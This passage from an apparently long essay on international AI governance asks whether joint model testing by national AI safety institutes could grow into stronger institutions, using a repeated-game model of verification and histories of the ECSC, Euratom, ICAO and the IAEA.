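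| Developers gain from one test in place of many | Developers lobby several governments to accept a single result | Developers deal only with their home government |
| A secretariat has its own authority | Its staff make proposals that no member asked for | A member government sets the agenda |
| Political salience is low | Officials extend the work without involving their leaders | Leaders campaign on the subject or take it over |
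| All members accept the measure | A government accepts a score that hurts its own developer | Governments dispute scores whenever they dislike the consequences |
| Continuing gains are larger than the gain from leaving | Members stay after a decision that costs them something | Members stop sharing the first time it costs them |
| No single member can withdraw the models | Joint tests of leading models continue after one government refuses access | Tests stop, or shrink to older and public models |

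Developers benefit from merging several tests into one only if the law would otherwise require them to take several. Where testing is voluntary, they can decline the extra tests. Political spillover from AI testing therefore probably needs compulsory tests in at least a few large markets first. National legislatures, which the Network does not control, would have to impose them.

A body's formal structure is a poor guide to whether its secretariat has authority of its own. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen bodies and agreements on AI, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Network scored three out of five, on the basis of a 2024 US government document. That score counts formal features and doesn't show whether the staff could put forward a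 plan that Britain or the United States opposed. Even for the EU, which has the strongest common staff of any Network member, Pavlidis considers in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* whether AI needs a more robust supranational agency.

Heidebrecht counts low salience and a favourable public among the conditions that helped the Commission in digital policy, but the salience of AI may already be rising. The London think tank Chatham House predicted in 2026 that political attention to AI would increase within 24 months as its economic effects grew. The details of test settings may still stay obscure, but pre-release access probably won't. The conditions can also conflict, because compulsory tests would give developers a reason to want a single shared test but would also bring AI testing into national politics.

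The condition about withdrawing models has no counterpart in Haas's list, although he did warn about partners of very different power. No member of the Coal and Steel Community could have removed all the coal from the common market. The US government could come close to doing the equivalent in the Network, since most of the leading models outside China come from American companies. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a partial solution because a government can't take back copies that others already have. But by then the developer has released the model, so testing can no longer affect the decision to release it.

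### The order of steps in the main proposals

People who design institutions for AI mostly don't expect joint testing to produce them unaided. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, proposes four types of institution:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would work out a common view of risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate
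- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced models and widen access to them
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring researchers, computing power and models together on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN

The paper calls expert consensus a promising first step and treats strict agreements between rival states as a more distant prospect. Still, none of the four institutions has to grow out of another, and each has its own obstacles. The climate panel's assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI existed in 2023. Standard-setting is slow, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. The Safety Project might not get adequate access to models.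 Ho and colleagues also describe a trade-off that directly affects the Network. A club of like-minded governments decides more easily, but it may then find it harder to bring in other countries.

Belfield's proposal, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, is closer to spillover. It begins with domestic laws that would make developers assess risks before large training runs, meet security requirements, report how they use their data centres, and eventually submit models to independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then develop in five phases: the institutes would run their first tests; the Network would build ways to share data and test together; governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits; monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the policies they promised; and inspectors would finally audit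 data centres. Belfield expects the early structures to create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and prevent free-riding, which is nearly Haas's argument.

The proposal departs from Haas in two ways. First, Belfield wants a permanent secretariat for the summits, but the host government would still lead it, so it would lack the independence that cultivated spillover requires. Second, Belfield adds an incentive from outside the testing work, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. The rule would have force because only a few countries control the supply of chips. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous training runs in a few visible data centres, and grants that the case would be much weaker otherwise.

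*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each of them to regulate companies. It would check whether Canada, for example, has adequate rules and enforces them. It is modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise the proposal in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A few major states could start by founding the body and agreeing on minimum standards and a way to certify compliance. They would then ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Other countries would join to protect their trade. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence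 purposes.

Certifying jurisdictions would solve part of the access problem. The international body would not need access to every developer's model, only good evidence that each national regulator can examine the models in its own territory. Developers would avoid foreign inspection, but every member would have to trust the others' regulators. The trade rules would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers would have to find out which AI system had helped to design a car or write its software, and a ban would have little effect on a country whose market the others depended on.

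Belfield turns to trade penalties, as do Trager and colleagues, where a neofunctionalist would expect the pressure to come from earlier cooperation. If they are right that penalties are necessary, joint testing has a smaller role. It could give governments a common way to judge who meets the standard, but it would not make them willing to act on that judgment.

### Several bodies, or no enforceable agreement

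Other writers doubt that the process would end in a single institution. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI to need a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with different members, and thinks governments will adapt existing bodies more often than they create new ones. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding this distributed system instead of consolidating it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that even most writers who take the IAEA as a model stress its limits. In Schmitter's terms, these writers expect spill-around, meaning more cooperation but no higher authority. Brookings considers this a sensible design, although Schmitter saw it as a failure to integrate.

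*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) offers evidence for the distributed view from 1,041 policy documents that major international bodies produced over a decade. The bodies pursued similar aims by different methods. To keep AI decisions accountable, for instance, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials with final authority, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov concludes that governments can cooperate problem by problem, in areas such as health, farming or cybersecurity, without adopting the same rules.

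That sounds like Mitrany's argument, but it is weaker for testing than for the subjects Turobov has in mind. Two countries can protect citizens equally well by different procedures, but two different tests of the same model may give scores that can't be compared. Agreement on aims is also easy to reach, because a hundred documents may support accountability without any of their writers having to decide whether to hold back a particular model.

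Overlapping bodies may also become rivals. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared its design with existing bodies. It would admit any sovereign state and put development first, while they code the Network as selecting members by shared values and concentrating on rights and safety. They describe China's move as competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build their own. The new organisation was still a proposal in June 2026 and scored only one out of five for its machinery. But if it is established, the Network is more likely to complete several links of the chain with Chinese developers still outside it.

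A government with a large market or control of a key input can also regulate at home and let the effects reach other countries. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews such proposals, including export controls on chips. These options weaken the case for a common body, because the governments best able to use them are the ones the body would most need. But the approach has limits. Chatham House notes that the EU expected other countries to copy its AI rules but that they have yet to do so.

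Chatham House makes the most direct case against the whole chain, arguing that neither leading power can politically accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States has no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them itself, and China cannot accept an agreement that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training processes. Developers have commercial reasons to resist transparency and verification, and most governments lack the staff and computing power to check what developers tell them. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the leading companies spend in a week.

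Some of this is already out of date. Chatham House described a US government that wanted to shield its industry from any regulation, but the same government has since reportedly told two companies to hold back new models. The argument about treaties still holds, because Washington gave those instructions alone. Since that argument concerns enforceable agreements, it is a strong argument against guaranteed access and a body that rules on disputes, and a much weaker one against a common method or comparable results among ten governments that already cooperate.

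Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. Schmitter also expected crises to decide whether a common body grew, but he was describing bodies with enough authority to be worth strengthening. In a crisis, a network that only writes test methods could give governments some trained staff and a procedure they had already tried, though they might still turn to their intelligence services instead. According to Chatham House, China objects to outsiders seeing weights and training processes, so an agreement that inspectors could check without seeing either would remove at least that reason for refusing.

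## Why verification decides how far cooperation can go: the formal argument

Some agreements need no inspectors because anyone who broke them would only hurt themselves, while others fail without inspection even if every member signed sincerely. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains fairly precisely why agreements differ in this way and how much checking each one needs.

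### Coordination and collaboration

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two kinds of problem that governments can solve by deciding jointly. In a coordination problem, the parties mainly want to avoid a mismatch. Stein calls the resulting conventions self-enforcing because anyone who breaks one immediately hurts themselves, as a driver who ignores a red light risks a crash whether or not the police are watching. In a collaboration problem, each party would like the others to keep the rule while it breaks the rule itself. The standard example is the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Collaboration needs some way to watch for cheating and make compliance worthwhile, so Stein expected it to produce more formal institutions than coordination would.

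Agreeing on a common test method is mostly a coordination problem. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes each gain 3 when their scores are comparable and 1 when they are not. They may disagree about which method to adopt, but once they have chosen one, neither has a reason to secretly use another, because its gain would drop from 3 to 1. Restraint is a collaboration problem, because a developer might gain 3 when everyone holds back a risky model but 5 when it secretly carries on while its rivals wait.

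*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) warns against treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as the only model of cooperation, since coordination problems have very different properties. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) notes that earlier theorists had counted choosing telecommunications standards among the easier cases and had implied that dilemmas were more common in world politics. *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin 1992) argues that multilateral arrangements can be a workable and efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. If so, the Network could be a good place to agree on test methods but a poor one to agree on restraint.

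A government's success in following a common method is only weak evidence that it would keep a promise of restraint. Suppose that 95 per cent of governments that would keep the promise follow the method, and so do 90 per cent of those that would secretly break it. An observer who thought a government 50 per cent likely to keep its promise should raise that estimate to only about 51 per cent after seeing it follow the method.

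Agreeing on a common method is a coordination problem only while the scores have no consequences. If a high score could delay a model from a country's own developer, that country's testing institute would have a reason to put less effort into elicitation. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a low score reflected a harmless model or a weak test.

### The game repeated

States sometimes cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked why they cooperate in some cases and not in others. Part of the usual answer is that they expect to deal with each other again. A simple model shows how far that expectation can replace an enforcer.

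Two parties promise to hold back a certain kind of model. In each period that both keep the promise, each receives *c*. A party that secretly breaks it receives *t* for that period. The other party detects the breach at the end of the period with probability *q*. Detection ends cooperation for good, and each party then receives *p* per period, where *t* > *c* > *p*. A payoff next period is worth *d* times the same payoff now, so a patient party has a *d* close to 1.

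Keeping the promise for ever is worth *c* + *dc* + *d*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *d*). A single breach brings an extra *t* − *c* now. With probability *q*, it also costs the party *c* − *p* in every later period, a loss worth *d*(*c* − *p*)/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × *d*(*c* − *p*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *t* − *c*

Rearranging gives the lowest detection rate that will do:

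*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*t* − *c*) / (*d*(*c* − *p*))

We only need to check whether a single breach would benefit a party. A party that gets away with one breach faces the same choice in the next period, so if one breach wouldn't benefit it, a series of them wouldn't either.

Take *c* = 3, *p* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. A developer that loses all future cooperation then loses 18 in today's terms. If *t* is 5, a breach gains 2, and a detection rate of 2/18, or 0.11, is enough to deter it. If *t* is 20, the gain is 17 and the required rate rises to 0.94. If *t* is 22, the gain is 19, and no detection rate is enough, because the developer would lose only 18 even if detection were certain. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

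Patience matters as much as temptation. If *t* stayed at 5 but *d* were 0.5, the parties would have to detect every breach. A developer that expects the next year or two to decide the competition may well discount the future that heavily.

### False alarms

Verification can also produce false alarms. Let *f* be the chance per period that the parties wrongly conclude that somebody has cheated and end their cooperation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, leave such errors out of their model but note that a deal is harder to sustain when they are more likely, because a state may be punished even though it complied.

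In the repeated game, false alarms do damage in two ways. Cooperation that may end by mistake is worth less, so a cheat has less to lose. Honesty is also less of a protection, since a breach raises the chance of collapse only from *f* to *q*. The condition becomes:

*q* − *f* ≥ (*t* − *c*)(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)) / (*d*(*c* − *p*))

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent lowers the present value of the cooperation at stake from 18 to about 12.4 and raises the required detection rate for *t* = 5 from 0.11 to 0.21.

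| Payoff from a secret breach (*t*) | Detection rate needed with no false alarms | Detection rate needed with 5 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.94 | No rate suffices |
| 22 | No rate suffices | No rate suffices |

A more sensitive check can therefore be worse than a less sensitive one if it raises more false alarms. At *t* = 5, for example, a check that catches 15 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm will sustain restraint, but one that catches 20 per cent and wrongly accuses somebody in 5 per cent of periods will not.

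### What the model leaves out

The two parties in the model are identical, but governments differ. Stein describes cases in which only some parties are tempted to cheat and the rest just need assurance, so the agreement requires different things of each. Restraint in AI would be more like these cases, since most members of the Network have no leading developer to restrain. In the model, a government and its developers also count as one party, although a company could break a promise without its government knowing.

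Stein doubted that repetition does much to help states cooperate. He argued that states can't assume the game will go on indefinitely, because they can disappear, and that the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation makes them cheat first. This objection is stronger when military survival is at stake than in the routine business of ten friendly governments, but some people expect advanced AI to affect military survival too.

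The model holds payoffs fixed, but in practice the reward for a breach could grow as the technology improves. Politics can also change the payoffs. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

The timing of the gain and of the checks matters most. Suppose a breach yields 22 per period, spread evenly over the period, and the other party checks ten times as often. Each check then needs only about a 10 per cent chance of catching the breach, because early detection cuts off most of the gain. More frequent checks would not help if the whole gain arrived at once, for instance through an irreversible release of model weights.

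### Inspection that reveals too much

So far, a higher detection rate has had no downside. Coe and Vaynman's model adds one. In the model, one state may arm, and another may respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. They can avoid this with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the second gives it better terms in return on whatever they dispute. The first state can either open itself to inspection or stay closed, leaving the second to rely only on spies and satellites.

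If inspection revealed nothing except whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This differs from the case of *t* = 22 because the cheat in the repeated game collects its gain while the other party is still holding back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming takes time and perfect inspection reveals it at once, so the other state can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Cheating therefore gains the first state nothing it could not have had by refusing the deal, and the deal saves both states the cost of arming.

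But inspectors usually learn other things too. A visit to a military base may show them how to attack it. A deal therefore has to meet a transparency requirement, which sets the least openness that will deter cheating, and a security requirement, which sets the most openness the inspected state can safely allow. Suppose inspectors must be able to catch 60 per cent of breaches to deter cheating, but enough openness to catch more than 40 per cent would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. No agreement is then possible, even if neither state wants an arms race. If better procedures raised the safe limit to 70 per cent, any level between 60 and 70 would work.

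Because of this conflict, refusing to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors before 2003 to protect its leader's security, even though it had no banned weapons left to hide.

The conflict is worse when the forbidden activity is small, fast, similar to legitimate work or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and don't look like civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. AI seems to have all these problems, since a forbidden training run may take place in a data centre that also runs permitted ones and holds the developer's most valuable secrets. How serious the problems are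 depends on which facts an inspector can check without seeing the rest.

Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease the conflict. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied, provided both sides trusted the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better sensors could let each state watch the other from outside. Open societies should also find it easier to make deals with one another, because outsiders can already learn a lot about them. Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three periods of military rivalry, chosen for variety. It better supports the claim that the conflict is common than any claim about how often it is decisive. AI developers would often fear that a competitor could copy their methods, a danger that exists between allies as well as enemies.

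### When everyone complies

States keep most of the agreements they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded that enforcement was largely irrelevant. In their view, most breaches came from vague rules, lack of capacity or unexpected change, and the remedies were technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more transparency. This view is encouraging for a network of testing institutes, which can offer help and transparency but can't punish anyone.

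Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which agreements to sign. They compared the scholars they were answering to a school-board member who supports cuts to music funding. She finds about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a rival district that made no cuts, but she doesn't check whether her own orchestras have switched to easier music. A record of good compliance may likewise show only that the agreements required little. Interpreting it also requires knowing the depth of cooperation, or how much the agreements changed what states did.

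In their own model, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. The model assumes that the countries detect cheating and calculates how long punishment must last to deter it. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The repeated game has the same structure. As an agreement requires more, *t* − *c* is likely to grow faster than *c* − *p*, so a detection rate high enough for a shallow agreement is too low for a deep one.

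Downs and colleagues found that enforcement had grown as world trade rules and European integration deepened. Arms control fits this pattern less well, because the treaties of the late Cold War made large cuts without provisions for enforcement. They answer that the cuts were less of a sacrifice than they looked because the Soviet system was collapsing. That may be true, but it shows how much their argument depends on guessing what would have happened without a treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

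The argument applies to developers' promises as much as to governments' compliance with the July guidance. A company that promises not to release a model above a certain level of danger can have a perfect record for years if none of its planned models comes near that level.

Deeper agreements may also need fewer members. Downs and colleagues suggest, while leaving the question open, that a small group that excludes states likely to cheat can set stricter rules and enforce them, whereas a large group may have to settle for shallow cooperation. This trade-off would make AI agreements difficult, because a deep agreement without China would leave out a country with leading developers.

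### Institutions that supply information

The argument so far treats detection as a precondition for cooperation. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane reversed this order, arguing that governments create institutions partly to get the information they need to cooperate. He borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay full price for any, so owners of good cars don't sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect makes some of those trades possible. International institutions can similarly help governments cooperate by setting standards for conduct and giving members more equal information about one another.

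In the repeated game, such an institution raises *q*. It might also lower *f*, because officials who know each other's methods can clear up a suspicious result before anyone acts on it. Keohane adds that institutions link issues, so that a breach on one subject damages a member's standing on others. Suppose a cheat also lost other benefits worth 2 per period, which would reduce *p* from 1 to −1. The detection rate needed at *t* = 20 would fall from 0.94 to 0.47, and restraint would become possible even at *t* = 22. The threat to withdraw those benefits has to be believable, though, and governments that value the other cooperation may not want to end it.

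Keohane also thought that new institutions usually build on old ones, which create mutual confidence and make each further agreement easier to negotiate. He reinterpreted Haas's idea of spillover to mean that members who expect an arrangement to expand to new subjects have more favours to trade now. This is probably the best theoretical case for starting with test methods. Institutes that already exchange logs and staff would have part of what they need to check a harder promise.

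This reply has limits. Keohane himself observed that coordination doesn't involve severe information problems, because the parties have every reason to be open with each other. An institution that has handled only coordination has therefore had little practice at detecting concealment. He also warned that governments may not create an institution even if it would be useful. And when a deal depends on information that a member can't safely reveal, an institution helps only if the member trusts it with the secret or if it can check the member's promise without learning the secret.

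### Smaller promises

Another reply is to divide a large promise into small ones, so that less is at stake in each breach. This helps when a breach of any one promise puts all the cooperation at risk. If *t* − *c* and *c* − *p* both simply fall by half, the required detection rate stays the same, because it depends on their ratio.

When *t* = 20, the parties need to detect a breach 94 per cent of the time. If they split the promise into ten parts, each worth a tenth of the temptation, and check each part separately, a party that breaks all ten has to escape ten checks. If the checks are independent, each needs only slightly more than a 25 per cent chance of catching a breach for the total chance of detection to reach 94 per cent. A party that breaks only one part gains a tenth as much but has just as much to lose if caught.

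Splitting works only if the parts are separate. If one secret data centre could evade all ten checks, the parties would gain nothing from it. Splitting also doesn't help when *t* = 22, because a party could still break all the promises together and would benefit even if detection were certain. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they expect further progress to depend on coping with much stronger temptations to cheat.

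## What earlier technical bodies became

Several international bodies that began with one technical task are now more than fifty years old, and their history can partly show whether an easy first agreement leads governments to harder ones. A few gained authority they lacked at the start, while others still do much the same job. They differed in what their members shared, how they measured it, who held secrets, and how much outside pressure they faced.

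### Coal and steel

Six countries signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) in Paris on 18 April 1951. It gave the Community's High Authority powers that few international bodies have had. The Authority's nine members decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. They could issue binding decisions, levy up to 1 per cent on coal and steel production, and send officials with the powers of national tax inspectors into companies. A company that knowingly gave the Authority false information risked a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover. The Authority had to keep trade secrets, and a company could sue for damages if a leak harmed it. The Authority's work was mostly checking tonnes and prices, which companies recorded anyway.

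The Coal and Steel Community, the best-known case of spillover, began with the power to make binding decisions, the highest step on the scale of institutions. It can therefore show only whether authority over one industry extends to others, not whether meetings and voluntary standards turn into authority.

Cooperation quickly extended beyond coal and steel. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community took up its duties on 10 August 1952, according to an early Community report. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the six member states met at Messina and agreed to work towards a common market and a common organisation for nuclear energy. The European Economic Community and Euratom, the atomic energy community, came into being on 1 January 1958, less than seven years after the Paris treaty.

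It is less clear who wanted this. The ECSC's *Resolution adopted by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the Member States* (1955) gave the preparatory work to government delegates, who would call on the High Authority for any help they needed. CVCE reports that the ministers disagreed about supranational institutions and about wider powers for the Coal and Steel Community. That fits Moravcsik's account of bargaining governments better than Haas's account of ambitious officials, although a diplomatic resolution would be unlikely to mention lobbying by steelmakers.

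A bigger problem for Haas's account is that the first task went badly. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". When the common market opened in February 1953, governments gave up tariffs and quotas that were not then protecting anyone, but kept helping their own steelmakers with cheap loans, tax credits and favourable rail rates. By 1954 the High Authority admitted that breaches of its pricing rules were more common than compliance. It tried to permit deviations of up to 2.5 per cent from published prices, but French and Italian producers sued and won. In 1959, with coal in surplus, the High Authority asked for the emergency powers in the treaty, but France, Germany and Italy refused.

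The six also gave the new Economic Community a weaker executive. The High Authority could fine companies and withhold payments, but the new Commission could only take a government to court for a ruling that carried no penalty. In Schmitter's terms, integration in 1958 gained scope (the range of issues covered) but lost level (the authority of the shared institutions), a combination he calls "muddle-about". The Economic Community later acquired far more authority than the coal and steel body had.

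Alter and Steinberg suggest that the first body may have helped the second in a different way. Governments had seen that their ministers could control the High Authority, so another common institution looked less threatening. Negotiators also reused much of the Paris treaty, including the procedure, later extremely important, by which national courts refer questions to the European Court. A weak body can apparently prepare the way for a stronger one by reassuring governments and leaving them a draft to work from, whereas Haas had expected success to prepare the way.

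Governments granted the Commission the emergency powers in 1981, after seven years of crisis in the steel industry, and compulsory quotas then covered about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg give four reasons why governments agreed, one of which is that the treaty would expire after fifty years, so the Commission could not keep the powers for good. The treaty expired in 2002, and few people noticed. Governments wary of a permanent AI authority might accept strong powers if those also had an expiry date.

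This unflattering account of the Community is based mainly on its economic rules. Alter and Steinberg accept that it also achieved its main purpose, which was to assure Germany's neighbours that Germany would not again dominate the continent. But that leaves little for spillover to explain. The economic historian Alan Milward reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. According to van der Harst (2008), he denied that pressure from supranational bodies and cross-border lobbies had made integration inevitable.

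### An army and an atomic energy community

The same six governments also tried to create a shared army. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed it in October 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War had made West German rearmament more pressing. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly in effect rejected the treaty by voting 319 to 264 to postpone discussing it (Deschamps, 1997, *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*). A planned European Political Community, whose draft treaty dates from March 1953 (UNC, 2017), failed along with the defence treaty.

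The historian Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the vote. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended in 1953, so rearming Germany seemed less urgent. The French election of 1951 had strengthened the treaty's opponents. The Assembly also disapproved of the concessions West German negotiators had won, which removed the clauses that discriminated against their country. Deschamps adds that American pressure to ratify annoyed French deputies.

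The vote supports Hoffmann's view that governments will share authority over trade long before they share it over security. It supports Hooghe and Marks almost as well, because the public also debated the army furiously. However, Pleven proposed the army six months before the coal and steel treaty existed, so the vote is not a clear example of failed spillover.

The most useful lesson for AI may be about timing. Almost four years passed between the proposal and the vote, and the fear behind the proposal faded. West Germany rearmed anyway, inside NATO, from May 1955. A frightening AI incident could likewise produce a treaty that loses support before parliaments vote on it, especially if governments can respond more easily through an existing alliance.

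Euratom looked more promising because energy was a practical need, and the Suez crisis of 1956 had disrupted Europe's oil supply. Deschamps's *Euratom* describes the bargain that followed, in which France, which wanted the atomic community most, gave way on the common market and Germany became more accommodating about Euratom. According to Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, the founders held the functionalist belief that joint work on the technology would make political integration more likely.

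Euratom has strong inspection powers. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), inspectors have access at all times to places and data connected with nuclear material and to the people who deal with it. If anyone resists an inspection, the president of the EU's Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel it. The Commission can put a company that breaks the rules under outside administration for up to four months or take away its nuclear material. But the inspectors have no rights over material that a member state is processing for defence or keeps in a military establishment.

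Euratom's powers did not lead to wider ones. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* first points to the members' differing aims. France wanted to keep its military programme independent and to promote its own type of reactor, while partners without a military programme bought American reactors. Euratom had no levy of its own, and each government wanted benefits in return for its contribution, so the joint research centre was split between four countries. Étienne Hirsch, the head of Euratom's Commission, offended de Gaulle by approaching the United States himself in 1961 and lost his post the next year. By then, the fear of an oil shortage had also receded. Fouquet (2019) still describes Euratom as a single-sector treaty in which the European Parliament's role is to give opinions and observe.

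Euratom had many of the features recommended in the formal argument, including a measurable quantity, intrusive inspection and penalties. These features were enough to sustain a demanding agreement on civil nuclear material, but they did not make the members want to share anything else.

### Civil aviation

Aviation is the most encouraging case for the Network. The Chicago Convention, signed by fifty-two countries in December 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to set common standards for matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness. Half a century later, ICAO still had no mechanism to ensure that governments enforced those standards. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* describes how its role then changed within four years. In 1995 some members raised the problem, and ICAO began assessing countries that volunteered. It completed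 67 assessments in two years and found weak safety supervision around the world. The heads of national aviation authorities recommended mandatory audits in 1997, ICAO's assembly agreed in 1998, and the programme began on 1 January 1999.

The auditors examine governments. They check whether a country has an effective system for supervising aviation safety and how far it applies ICAO's standards. Every member had to sign the same memorandum, without changes. The main sanction is publicity, which ICAO has increased in stages:

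- In the voluntary programme, only the country concerned saw its results.
- From 1999, all members could read a summary.
- From 2004, members received the full report and the public could see a summary.
- From 2007, members learned immediately of any significant safety concern that a country had failed to resolve.

Warwick, reporting on the 1998 assembly for *Flight International*, called these ICAO's first "enforcement" powers. ICAO's council president, Assad Kotaite, said that he disliked sanctions and that the organisation should combine pressure with help. He also said that nobody had questioned the budget of $5 million to audit all 185 members over three years. An audit report on a regulator may embarrass a government, but it reveals little that a military or commercial rival could use.

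ICAO also faced outside pressure. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether foreign regulators met ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that failed could not add services to the United States. ICAO attributes its audit programme to members' concern about safety, but the American assessments probably made a common audit more attractive, because governments facing them had reason to prefer a body in which they had a vote.

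ICAO's mandatory audits began 54 years after its founding and four years after its first voluntary assessments. The four-year interval offers only limited encouragement to the AI institutes that began joint tests in 2024, because ICAO's members had already accepted a treaty and a detailed set of standards. Airlines also need permission to land in another country, while an AI company can often reach foreign users over the internet without it, so governments have less power to exclude an unsafe AI product.

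### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with a mandate to promote civil nuclear energy and guard against its military use. At first its inspections, known as safeguards, covered only the materials and plants that particular agreements placed under them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such obligation, and any inspections of their civil plants depend on voluntary offers.

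Safeguards work much like a bank audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109.5, either half a kilogram has gone missing or the measurements are slightly wrong. Half a kilogram is small compared with the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb. But a measurement error of 1 per cent, which is 1 kilogram at a plant that handles 100 kilograms a year, is 80 kilograms at a plant that handles 8,000, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

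Such an audit can only cover material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large secret weapons programme that annual inspections of declared sites had left "virtually undetected" (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) begin their history, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, by noting that some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. They mainly blame the safeguards system itself, but also criticise how the IAEA applied it.

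Fixing the system was partly a political problem. The IAEA Bulletin (1997) reports that some governments wanted inspectors only to check declarations, and opposed "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material. Members were also sensitive about the use of other countries' intelligence. In principle the IAEA already had authority to check that a declaration was complete, as a text archived by the Acronym Institute explains, but it had few tools to do so. Its board reaffirmed a right to special inspections in 1991 and 1992. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

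*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year effort that ended in 1997 with a new type of agreement giving inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA reported that its board had approved 46 of these agreements by mid-December 1999, and the Congressional Research Service counted 148 signed and 129 in force by October 2017. It therefore took the IAEA 13 years from its founding to reach comprehensive safeguards and 40 to reach wider access, which remained optional for each country. Both expansions addressed a serious danger, and the second followed an undeniable failure.

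### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has more than 180 members. It bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

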